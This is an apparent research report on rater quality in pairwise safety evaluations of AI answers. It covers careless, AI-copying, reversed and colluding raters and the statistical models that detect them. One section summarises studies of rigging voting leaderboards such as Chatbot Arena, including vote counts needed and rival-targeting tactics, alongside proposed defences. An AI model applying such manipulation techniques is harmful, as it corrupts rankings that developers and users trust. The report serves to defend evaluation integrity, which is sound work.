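| Reversed | All raters are equally competent | None | No rater is worse than chance |
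| Coordinated | Errors are independent | Errors are independent | Errors are independent |
| Selective | All raters are equally competent | Each rater is equally competent on all items | Each rater is equally competent on all items |
| Differently principled | All raters respond to the same scores | All raters respond to the same scores | All raters respond to the same scores |

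## Careless and random raters

Some careless raters click at random, some always click the same side, and some rush. Two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who decides in ten seconds has seen little more than the opening lines. Rushed votes are not necessarily random, since a glance is enough to see which answer is longer or starts with a refusal. Other raters ask a chatbot which answer is safer and submit its verdict. Competence models work well for random clicking and, with an extra term, for one-sided clicking, but they work badly for copied AI verdicts.

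### How random votes bend the scale

Suppose 30% of raters choose between the two items at random and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model. If careful raters prefer an item with probability *p*, it receives a share of 0.7*p* + 0.15 of all votes. A plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes then underestimates every gap between the items' scores, and wide gaps the most.

| Preference among careful raters | Share of all votes | True score gap | Fitted score gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap |
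|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 58% |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 37% |

No item can win more than 85% of the votes, so a direct comparison can never show a gap above 1.73. The scale therefore shrinks unevenly, and the widest differences, such as the one between a refusal and complete instructions for a weapon, are distorted most.

Bending can put items in the wrong order even when the spam is spread evenly over all pairs. Suppose item A scores 2.2 above a reference item and raters compare the two directly. The fitted gap is 1.27. Item B scores only 2.0 above the reference, but raters compare both with a third item halfway between them. Each gap of 1.0 is fitted as 0.67, so B's fitted score is 1.34 above the reference, which ranks B above A.

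The guessing model removes this distortion because it includes the coin tosses. If raters have made too few comparisons for separate estimates, the analyst can fit a single *q* for the whole crowd and estimate it roughly from very easy gold pairs. If the crowd gets 85% of these pairs right, and any attentive rater would get them all right, *q* is about 0.7. The correction does not restore the information lost to spam, so showing that most careful raters prefer an item on a 60–40 pair still takes about twice as many votes as it would without the spam.

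### Finding raters who favour one side

If the software places items at random, a rater who always clicks left distorts the scores in the same way as one who tosses a coin. The distortion is worse when positions are fixed. For example, if 30% of raters always click left, an item on the left that only 40% of careful raters prefer will win 58% of the votes.

The interface can encourage this behaviour. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for raters who favoured one side when comparing image quality. For one set of images they flagged 20 raters, 13 of whom had never clicked the right-hand button. The cause was that the left-hand button was selected by default.

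Counting left and right clicks does not reliably identify such raters. A careful rater who judges six randomly placed pairs has a 3% chance of clicking the same side every time, so about 11 in a crowd of 346 careful raters would do so. In the reading-difficulty data, two raters each clicked left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the pairs and the other on three. The method of Xu, Xiong and colleagues flagged only the second rater.

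Their model records a vote as 1 for the left item and −1 for the right:

vote = (score of left item − score of right item) + γ + noise

Here γ is the rater's preference for the left position, which the model assumes to be zero for most raters. To estimate which raters have a nonzero γ, the method gives each rater a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the rest of the data as the rater's real position variable but no effect on the votes. It then fits the model with a penalty that at first holds every position effect at zero and is gradually relaxed.

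A biased rater's real variable should become nonzero before its knockoff. For an unbiased rater, the two are equally likely to come first, so the number of knockoffs that come first estimates the number of raters flagged by mistake. If 20 real variables and 2 knockoffs have come first by a certain point, about 10% of the 20 flagged raters are probably unbiased. The method stops at the latest point where this ratio is within a chosen limit.

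In simulations with 50 biased raters among 150 and a 10% limit on false flags, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and between 9.5% and 12.6% of its flags were false. In a study where 94 volunteers judged which of two people was older, the method flagged 17. Three had clicked only one side, but others were less obvious, such as a rater with 213 clicks on the left and 66 on the right. About two of the 17 may have been unbiased.

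The final step of this method keeps the votes of flagged raters and subtracts each rater's estimated γ, so Bugakova and colleagues are mistaken when they object that it discards those votes. The subtraction works for a rater with a mild preference for one side, but not for one who always clicks left. Subtracting γ reduces all of that rater's votes to zero, and the zeros count as evidence in the linear model that all the items are equal. Removing such raters would be better.

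### FactorBT

Bugakova and colleagues deal with side preferences in a model called FactorBT. In the notation used here, it is

P(rater prefers *i*) = *q* B(*d*) + (1 − *q*) B(*bx*)

With probability *q* the rater follows the item scores. Otherwise the choice depends only on position. The variable *x* is 1 if item *i* is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and *b* measures how strongly the rater prefers the left. When *b* is 0, this is the guessing model, in which a rater who doesn't follow the scores picks either side with equal probability. The model can include other irrelevant features, such as background design, each with its own *b*.

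Knowing a rater's bias toward one side makes some of their votes more informative. Suppose a rater follows the items 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6) and otherwise clicks left 95% of the time (*b* = 3). On a pair with equal scores, a vote for the left item has a 44% chance of being informed, compared with 94% for a vote for the right item. The ordinary guessing model would give both votes a 60% chance.

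FactorBT also differs from adding a side term to the log-odds. If the better item is on the right and the gap is 4, the same rater chooses it only 61% of the time under FactorBT. A rater with a β of 1 and an additive side term that produces the same choices on equal pairs would choose it 96% of the time. FactorBT therefore suits raters who stop reading for a while, while the additive term suits those who fall back on one side only when unsure. Very easy pairs with the better item on the rater's less favoured side can distinguish the two.

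The evidence for FactorBT is mixed. When Bugakova and colleagues added simulated left-clickers to the reading-difficulty data, until there were as many of them as real workers, only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. But when they added a mixture of left-clickers and spammers who always favoured one search engine to comparisons of search results, Crowd-BT seemed more stable, and they could not explain why. In a simulation with 40 comparisons per rater, FactorBT's estimates of how often raters followed the items correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but its estimates of their biases correlated at only about 0.5. Forty comparisons may therefore be enough to identify an unreliable rater, but not to estimate how strong the rater's bias is.

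### Adding spammers to real data

Shejole and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods by adding simulated spammers to the face-age dataset. They tested four kinds of spam: raters who chose at random, raters who always favoured one side, hostile raters who gave inverted answers, and an equal mixture of all three. They added spammers in steps until there were 0.8 for every original rater, or 44.4% of all raters. Each spammer made roughly 61 comparisons, about as many as an original rater. They averaged the results over ten random sets of spammers and ten random starting points.

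The last step is hard for a model that gives every rater equal weight, as simple arithmetic shows. The table assumes that sides are random and that hostile raters reverse the Bradley-Terry verdict.

| Spammers making up 44.4% of raters | Votes for an item that 90% of careful raters prefer |
|---|---|
| Random or one-sided | 72% |
| Hostile | 54% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 66% |

Before the spammers arrived, all eight methods performed about equally well. Their rank correlations with the true ages, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.56 to 0.58. As spam increased, the methods separated into three groups:

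- BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best. HTCV is a version of HBTL that uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one.
- Crowd-BT and FactorBT came next.
- Plain Bradley-Terry, Rank Centrality and BARP fell substantially. Rank Centrality scores items by a random walk over the comparisons, and BARP models each rater's bias towards groups of items. None of the three estimates competence.

FactorBT's ranking is uncertain, because it is just behind the leaders in the paper's main text but among the methods that degrade in an appendix. Its ranking may depend on the kind of spam. FactorBT can ignore a hostile rater but cannot reverse the rater's votes, so it should do worse when many raters are hostile.

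The experiment also favoured the competence models because the simulated spammers never changed their behaviour, whereas a real rater may start carefully and become careless after an hour. The random and hostile spammers also correspond to β = 0 and β = −1 in BoRaEM's own model.

### When the plain model does better

A competence model can also make a ranking worse. In another simulation, Shejole and colleagues gave 500 raters β values between 0 and 1, so none was hostile, and had them compare 100 items. When data were sparse, plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality ranked the items more accurately than BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per rater. A competence model must estimate about 600 parameters from that data, compared with about 100 for plain Bradley-Terry.

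The competence models were better at every sample size when β ranged from −1 to 1. But half of the raters in that range were hostile, so their votes cancelled out the others' on average and left almost no signal for the plain model to detect. Few real crowds are likely to have so many hostile raters. A study with only a few comparisons per rater and no sign of hostile raters should use the plain model, or a guessing model with one *q* for everyone.

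### How common AI answers are

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the research platform Prolific with records of 712,930 submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of submissions, although 68% of them had done so at least once. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small study could easily have none of them or several. The true rate could be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower because the study included only weekly ChatGPT users.

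Other platforms may be much worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They suspected, based on copying and pasting and on participants' admissions, that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used AI.

Estimates of how often AI agents complete whole surveys on their own also vary. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* for a figure of at most 1% on most platforms. Part of the difference may be that careless people also fail such tests.

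Ordinary attention checks do little to stop a capable AI agent. Moss reports in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* that one built by the political scientist Sean Westwood passed 99.8% of them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test in which Prolific's own authenticity checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific, however.

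People who use a chatbot for only some questions are easier to detect with comprehension checks. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected AI users passed such a check, compared with 91% of other participants, even though the chatbots the researchers tested could pass it. The suspected users may have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. They were not faster than other participants, so screening out quick responses would have missed them.

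AI assistance is especially hard to detect in pairwise evaluations because a verdict is a single click, which leaves no writing style or pasted text to examine. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions. Researchers can still record when a rater copies the two responses from the page, but this would miss a rater who takes a screenshot instead.

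### Why copied AI verdicts look competent

Suppose nine raters judge the same pairs. Five work independently and are right 80% of the time. The other four copy the same AI model, which is also right 80% of the time. An independent rater agrees with any other rater on 68% of pairs, while the copiers always agree with each other. A copier therefore agrees with the other eight raters 80% of the time on average, so the copiers look more competent than the independent raters although they are no more accurate.

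Copiers also make the same errors as each other. With nine independent raters, the majority would be wrong on 2% of pairs. If four of the nine copy the AI, the majority is wrong on 13%, because whenever the AI is wrong, only one independent rater also has to be wrong to produce a wrong majority. A competence model can make this worse by giving the copiers extra weight, which pushes the error rate towards the AI's own 20%. Copiers will also usually pass consistency checks and easy gold pairs.

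*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for detecting raters who copy an AI model's verdicts. The researchers collect the model's verdicts on the pairs the raters judged, and select those on which it chose, say, the left answer. Among these pairs, they calculate how often two raters agree on the same pair, and subtract how often one rater's verdict on one pair matches the other's verdict on a different pair. Two raters who copied the model would choose left every time, so both rates would be 100% and their score would be zero. Raters who judge for themselves should agree more often on the same pair than on different ones, which gives a positive score.

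The method was tested on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, with some of the raters replaced by simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. The new score ranked a genuine rater above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid and Skene's EM method and 50% for chance. EM often did better when there were no AI copiers. The new method works less well if the raters and the researchers use different AI models. It also cannot tell copying from honest agreement, so careful experts who always reach the same verdict as the AI would score zero too.

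## Reversed and coordinated raters

A rater who reads "choose the safer answer" as "choose the more harmful one" can work carefully and still get almost every verdict backwards. A model that detects the reversal can use these votes. Reversed votes do more damage when several raters coordinate them or when a rater reverses verdicts only on certain items.

### One rater who misreads the instruction

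Suppose this rater picks the more harmful answer on 90% of clear pairs, where the score gap is wide. The flip model then estimates η at about 0.1. If the rater votes for answer A over answer B on a new clear pair, and the analyst has no other evidence, the odds are 9 to 1 that B is safer. A vote for B from a careful rater with an η of 0.9 would be equally strong evidence. The sensitivity model gets the same result with a negative β.

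The guessing model can only ignore such votes, so it would leave the odds at 1 to 1. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* reports that some raters in its unscreened crowd agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and describes them as systematically disagreeing with the majority. But its crowd raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each, and a random clicker would fall below 50% about half the time, so some of these raters may have been clicking at random. Easy gold pairs quickly distinguish random clickers from reversed raters. On 20 such pairs, a random clicker has a 2% chance of picking the safer answer five times or fewer, compared with 99% for the rater who misread the instruction.

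Reversing votes automatically can still go wrong. A rater who notices halfway through that they have been voting backwards will be 90% wrong at first and 90% right afterwards. This averages to an η of 0.5, so the model will discard all of their votes as random. Plotting accuracy over time would reveal the change. A rater who chooses the more helpful answer will also look reversed when the pair is a refusal and a set of weapon instructions, but reversing their votes on harmless pairs would count the more helpful answer as the more harmful one.

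### A coordinated minority

Suppose six raters judge independently, and each picks the safer answer on 75% of clear pairs. Four others have agreed to pick the more harmful answer every time. The more harmful answer then wins the vote on 47% of clear pairs, ties on 36% and loses on 18%.

The four coordinated raters can outvote the six independent ones because they vote against the safer answer every time. Over four pairs, an independent rater casts on average three votes for the safer answers and one against, a net of two votes in favor. A coordinated rater casts all four against, which cancels the net votes of two independent raters. A coordinated group therefore needs to make up only slightly more than a third of the crowd to reverse the overall vote.

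A model that allows reversed raters should be able to correct this, but it can explain the same votes in two ways. The table gives the best-fitting competences under each ranking.

| | True ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flip model, six independent raters | η = 0.75 | η = 0.25 |
| Flip model, four coordinated raters | η = 0 | η = 1 |
| Guessing model, six independent raters | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0 |
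| Guessing model, four coordinated raters | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 |

In the flip model, the sign symmetry described earlier makes both rankings fit equally well, so the starting values decide the result. Crowd-BT's usual starting values treat the raters as reliable, which leads to the reversed ranking. Since 55% of the votes favour the more harmful answers, the first scores put those answers on top. The six independent raters agree with these scores only 25% of the time, so the next step labels them as reversed and leaves the four coordinated raters at an η of 1. Trying more starting points and keeping the best fit does not help, because the two rankings are tied.

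The guessing model does worse here because it has to treat one of the two groups as guessing, and the four coordinated raters are perfectly consistent while the other six are not. On average, each clear pair multiplies the odds of the reversed ranking over the true one by about seven.

This example is consistent with the experiment by Shejole and colleagues, in which models that allow a negative β still worked with 44% hostile raters. If hostile raters make mistakes as often as honest ones, the honest majority still wins the overall vote, and a fit that starts from the assumption that raters are honest reaches the right ranking.

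In the six-and-four example, the flip model labels six of the ten raters as reversed, which is a warning sign. The usual assumption that most raters do better than chance would select the true ranking, but a trusting start relies instead on most *votes* being right. After fitting, an analyst should therefore count the raters on each side of 0.5 and be suspicious if most fall below it. This check fails if one person can open many accounts.

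It is safer to use a few trusted answers, as Chen and colleagues recommend for crowds like this one. The analyst only has to choose between two opposite rankings. If an expert judges five clear pairs, with a 10% chance of error on each, the majority will favor the wrong ranking less than 1% of the time.

### Lying about one item

A dishonest rater may lie only about an item they want to promote. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of pairs but reverses their own judgment whenever their employer's model appears, which happens in 5% of pairs. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. After 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so this 3-point drop can't be distinguished from chance. The drop would reach twice its standard error after about 700 comparisons.

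The effect on the promoted model can be large. Suppose honest raters prefer it to its opponents in 20% of pairs. If three of every ten raters reverse their votes on it, its share of the votes rises to 38%. In a plain Bradley-Terry fit, its score gap with its opponents shrinks from 1.4 to 0.5.

To find such raters, an analyst can compare each rater's accuracy on one item with their accuracy on the rest. Out of five pairs with the promoted model, such a rater would typically get one right. An honest rater with 80% accuracy gets one or none right only 0.7% of the time. But if the analyst runs this test on 100 honest raters and 40 items, about 27 of the 4,000 rater-item combinations will look this bad by chance. It is better to decide in advance which combinations to test, such as raters with links to a developer and that developer's models, and to pool the votes of raters who may be working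 together.

### What theory says about arbitrary adversaries

The examples so far assume a particular kind of dishonesty. Theorists have asked what an analyst can guarantee when dishonest raters may use any strategy and coordinate perfectly.

Without trusted answers or other outside information, honest raters generally need to be in the majority. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, prove this for Bradley-Terry votes. Suppose half the raters follow one set of scores and half follow another. The votes would look the same whichever half was honest, so no method can be right in both cases.

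Ordinary methods can fail well before that point. Datar and colleagues simulated votes on 200 items, with dishonest voters always choosing the lower-scoring item. When these voters made up about 30% of the total, Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, produced an essentially random order. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic in the six-and-four example. With the scores in the simulation, honest voters choose the better item about 69% of the time, so dishonest voters cancel them out when they make up about 28% of the total.

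Their own method asks many voters to compare an item with the same set of opponents. It looks for patterns of verdicts on which too many voters are far from the median voter, and removes those voters' verdicts on that item. They prove that the error shrinks as the study grows, as long as honest voters are a clear majority. In simulations against the most damaging strategy they tried, the method's error was about half that of Rank Centrality. But the thresholds in the proof for the faster version would not remove any verdicts until a study had about 10²¹ items, so they used looser ones in the experiments. The method also assumes that all honest voters are equally competent.

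Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, estimate the raters' error rates instead of a ranking. They extend the agreement equations from the start of this report to raters who may collude. If two raters have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, their agreement rate is

A = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂ + 2*c*

Here *c* is the covariance of their error probabilities, which is positive when they tend to err on the same questions. An honest rater has a *c* of 0 with everyone else. If at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* raters are honest and do better than chance, only one set of error rates can satisfy all the equations. With ten raters, at least seven must meet these conditions, so this guarantee doesn't cover the six-and-four example. Kleindessner and Awasthi also construct a case in which exactly half the raters are honest and the equations have two solutions, each making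 a different half look honest.

Their bound on the error of the estimates is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the bound therefore requires agreement rates 16 times as precise, or about 256 times as many questions. A greater problem for pairwise work is the assumption that an honest rater has the same error rate on every question. Honest raters all make more errors on close pairs, which gives them a positive *c* even without collusion. Using only pairs of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

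*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) shows when a rank-one table can be recovered after an adversary has changed some of its entries by any amount, and applies the result to crowdsourcing. This approach also fits agreement rates. For independent raters, the values of 2A − 1 form a rank-one table, apart from the diagonal, because each value is the product of two numbers, one for each rater in the pair.

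Honest raters can even be a minority if some trusted answers are available. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*) study workers who rate individual items, and assume that at least a known fraction α of them are reliable. The reliable workers must make independent errors and roughly agree with the study's manager about which items are better, but the others can behave in any way.

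Each worker rates only a few items, so the method first estimates each worker's full list of top items by assuming that the lists follow a small number of patterns. Reliable workers should have similar lists, so they form a large cluster. If α is 0.4, at most two separate clusters can be that large. The manager rates a small random sample of items and keeps the cluster that best matches those ratings.

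The manager's own ratings are essential when α is below one half, because dishonest workers could then copy the reliable workers' behaviour exactly on a shuffled set of the same items, and no one could tell from the workers' ratings alone which group was reliable. The manager rates items after the workers have finished, so that they cannot adapt to the manager's ratings.

The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, a set of items whose average quality is within ε of the true best set. The number of ratings each worker must give does not grow with the size of the study, but it scales at least as 1/(βα³ε⁴), where β is here the fraction of items to select. Selecting the top 10% to within 0.1, with an α of 0.4, takes 1.6 million ratings per worker, times an unspecified constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this requirement is probably higher than necessary. The practical idea, which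 is to group the raters by how they vote and then test each large group on a few trusted pairs, carries over to pairwise studies better than the numbers do.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also allows a dishonest majority. In principle, its method needs only *K*² honest annotators for questions with *K* possible answers, or four when there are two answers. But the number of adversaries it tolerates in practice depends on what additional information the analyst has.

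### Manipulation of public model rankings

Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena are more exposed to manipulation than closed studies, because anyone can vote and developers benefit from ranking higher. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user votes, but researchers have found that voters can often work out which model wrote an answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models one place took 163 to 3,125 dishonest votes. The attacker would also have to submit 10,000 to 196,000 prompts, because most match-ups do not include the chosen model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that an attacker can avoid most of these extra prompts by also voting in match-ups between other models, which changes the scores of the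 chosen model's rivals. A few hundred votes can then be enough to improve the chosen model's rank.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on a public dataset of about 100,000 votes. Adding dishonest votes equal to at most 10% of the total raised some models by as many as 20 places. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were the easiest to move. Manipulating a larger dataset took more votes, roughly in proportion to its size. None of these researchers manipulated a live ranking, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to do so.

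The operators worked with the researchers on defences that make dishonest votes harder to cast, including logins, limits on votes per account and tests for automated users. The researchers also proposed comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random on pairs they don't care about, but not one who follows the published ranking on those pairs and lies only about the chosen model. To catch the second kind of attacker, the site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users whose votes follow the alterations. Larger alterations made detection easier in simulations, but also made the published ranking less accurate.

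Some manipulation uses only honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places by adding honest votes on prompts that suited them, such as prompts in a particular language. Adding copies of models that lose to the chosen model but beat its rivals also raised models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places. A model of rater competence cannot detect either method, because the raters judge each pair correctly.

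The defences therefore have to change how the ranking uses the votes. Giving each group of prompts equal weight limits the benefit of submitting many favourable ones. To counter added models, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. A closed safety study can prevent both methods by fixing its prompts and models in advance. It can also make selective lying harder by assigning pairs at random and not letting raters skip them.

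## Experts who apply different standards of harm

Honest, careful raters may disagree because they have different ideas of what makes an answer safe. A statistical model that assumes one shared scale will tend to produce lower competence estimates for the smaller group. Some of the most detailed evidence of such disagreement comes from psychiatry.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The messages varied in severity and covered risks such as suicide, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity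 of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries" (how clearly the answer states the AI's limits).

Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the estimated share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and values below 0.40 count as poor under common guidelines.

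Disagreement was high on the most dangerous topics. The three psychiatrists' ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but the results show very slightly more disagreement on answers about hallucinations than on those about suicide. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm.

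In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it could not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A thought an answer's boundaries were adequate if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

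Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that more training would not resolve them. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The rubric may also have contributed to the dispute over boundaries. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, and Expert C seems to have applied that wording more literally than Expert A. They might have disagreed less with a clearer rubric.

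### What carries over to pairwise comparisons

The psychiatrists rated answers one at a time, and part of their disagreement would disappear in a pairwise study. Suppose one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 3, 2 and 1. The ICC is only 0.33, but both would choose the same answer in every pair.

Differences in strictness explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. Expert C gave 92% of the answers a 2 and averaged 2.1, compared with 3.8 for Expert A. Krippendorff's alpha, another reliability coefficient, was −0.20 for boundaries. Alpha counts a difference in average strictness as disagreement, so it would be negative here even if the three sets of ratings were otherwise unrelated. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. However, the ICC for boundaries was low but clearly above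 zero, so the ratings tended to rise and fall together, though weakly. In a pairwise study, Expert C would have seen no difference in boundaries on about 85% of pairs.

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask experts to rate countries. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested models that separate an expert's reliability from how the expert uses the rating scale. In simulations, these models outperformed simple averages when experts differed in both respects, and did about as well otherwise. Fitting such a model to the psychiatrists' ratings would show how much disagreement remained after correcting for strictness.

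Differences in priorities do affect pairwise comparisons, because they can change which answer wins. If one answer is cold but harmless and the other is warm but slightly risky, Expert A would probably choose the first and Expert B the second. The study does not report how often two psychiatrists' ratings put the same two answers in opposite orders, which is the figure needed for a pairwise study. Jafari and colleagues have released the ratings, so others could calculate it.

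The wording of the question also matters. On the rubric's harm scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and Expert C gave the highest average ratings of the three experts, 4.7 for severity and 4.8 for likelihood. The paper's conclusion that Expert C saw the most harm reverses the scales. Expert C was in fact the most lenient about harm, despite being the strictest about boundaries. A pairwise question that asks only "Which answer is safer?" leaves each expert to decide whether to judge safety by boundaries or by harm.

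### Datasets with many raters per item

Larger datasets show that disagreement about safety persists when more people rate each item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot and still reports many disagreements. In one part of the dataset, 123 people each judged all 350 conversations (*GRASP*, 2023). Extra raters make the average more precise, but disagreement remains if the population itself is divided.

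*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected harm ratings from 637 people on 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, with 20 to 30 raters per pair. Reliability was only 0.24, but the study deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55. These probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52 when raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, so a more specific question can remove part of the disagreement.

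Sorting raters into groups by age or politics is a poor substitute for studying individuals, however, because it would miss most of the differences between them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model allowed traits to interact.

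Raters' answers sometimes differ because of errors, or because more than one answer can be right. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments reviewed the cases where their answers differed. At first, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when both could be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted the comment differently.

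### Whether low agreement is a fault

People who build safety evaluations disagree about how to handle experts' different standards of harm. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One thought a benchmark must be reliable to be valid and wanted the field to work harder on reliability. Another had organized repeated training sessions, group discussions and rounds of annotation to get mental health experts to agree. A third thought that safety was subjective, since stereotypes differ around the world, and that a benchmark should cover the full range of views. Five interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

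There is good evidence that people can learn to apply a common standard. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with a background in AI safety followed written guidelines and reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.69 on two kinds of safety judgment. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators independently chose the same action, such as allowing or refusing a request, in 85.5% of 27,819 cases, although nearly two-thirds of their matching labels were "allow". Neither study compared agreement before and after training, and these annotators may have agreed more than the psychiatrists partly because their cases were easier.

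The opposing argument is that training can produce agreement by suppressing legitimate views. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions may lead experts to conform to the group. They also point out that averaging the ratings of experts with different philosophies is a policy choice, because the result may match nobody's view of good care. Expert B said that there is no objective test for a good response.

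Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. If a developer has a written safety policy and wants to know which model follows it better, raters should learn the policy, and low agreement is a fault. If the aim is to find out what clinicians or the public consider safe, training raters to agree would remove the views the study is meant to measure.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. If raters misunderstand or rush the task, they need better training and quality control. If the policy is ambiguous, it needs rewriting. If raters hold different values, someone has to decide whose views to represent. These causes can overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values, as it would for the psychiatrists' rule on boundaries.

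### Two standards on one scale

An example shows how a competence model handles a difference in values. Ten raters compare three answers to a person in distress. Answer A contains nothing harmful but doesn't say that it comes from an AI. Answer B says so but includes one slightly risky tip. Answer C is risky and doesn't say that it comes from an AI. Seven raters care most about direct harm and score the answers 2, 0 and −2. The other three care most about honesty about the AI's limits and score them 0, 2 and −2. Each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, based on their own scores, so the two groups are equally discerning.

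Suppose for simplicity that the fitted scores are the majority's. The sensitivity model can then describe the minority only by shrinking or reversing all the majority's gaps together. The majority's gaps for A–B, A–C and B–C are 2, 4 and 2, and the minority's are −2, 2 and 4. The least-squares value of β is the sum of the products of these gaps divided by the sum of the majority's squared gaps:

β = (2 × (−2) + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (2² + 4² + 2²) = 12/24 = 0.5

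The model therefore makes the minority look half as competent as the majority. Fitting β to the votes by maximum likelihood gives an even lower value, about 0.3. A β of 0.5 also predicts the minority's choices poorly.

| Pair | Majority's choices | Minority's choices | Prediction for minority (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 12% | 73% |
| A over C | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| B over C | 88% | 98% | 73% |

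The plain Bradley-Terry model does not detect the problem. If all ten raters judge each pair equally often, A beats B in 65% of votes, A beats C in 95%, and B beats C in 91%. A single set of scores fits these totals almost perfectly, with A slightly ahead of B. But each rater has a strong preference between A and B, and the apparent near-tie comes from combining opposite preferences.

### Telling dissent from noise

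Repeating pairs is the most direct test. A rater whose β really is 0.5 would give the same verdict twice on 67% of these three pairs on average, while a member of the minority would do so on 85%. The analyst needs about 27 repeated pairs for this difference from the model's prediction to reach twice its standard error. To keep raters' memory of their first verdicts from affecting the results, the analyst can use other pairs in which one answer has a disclaimer and the other has less risky advice.

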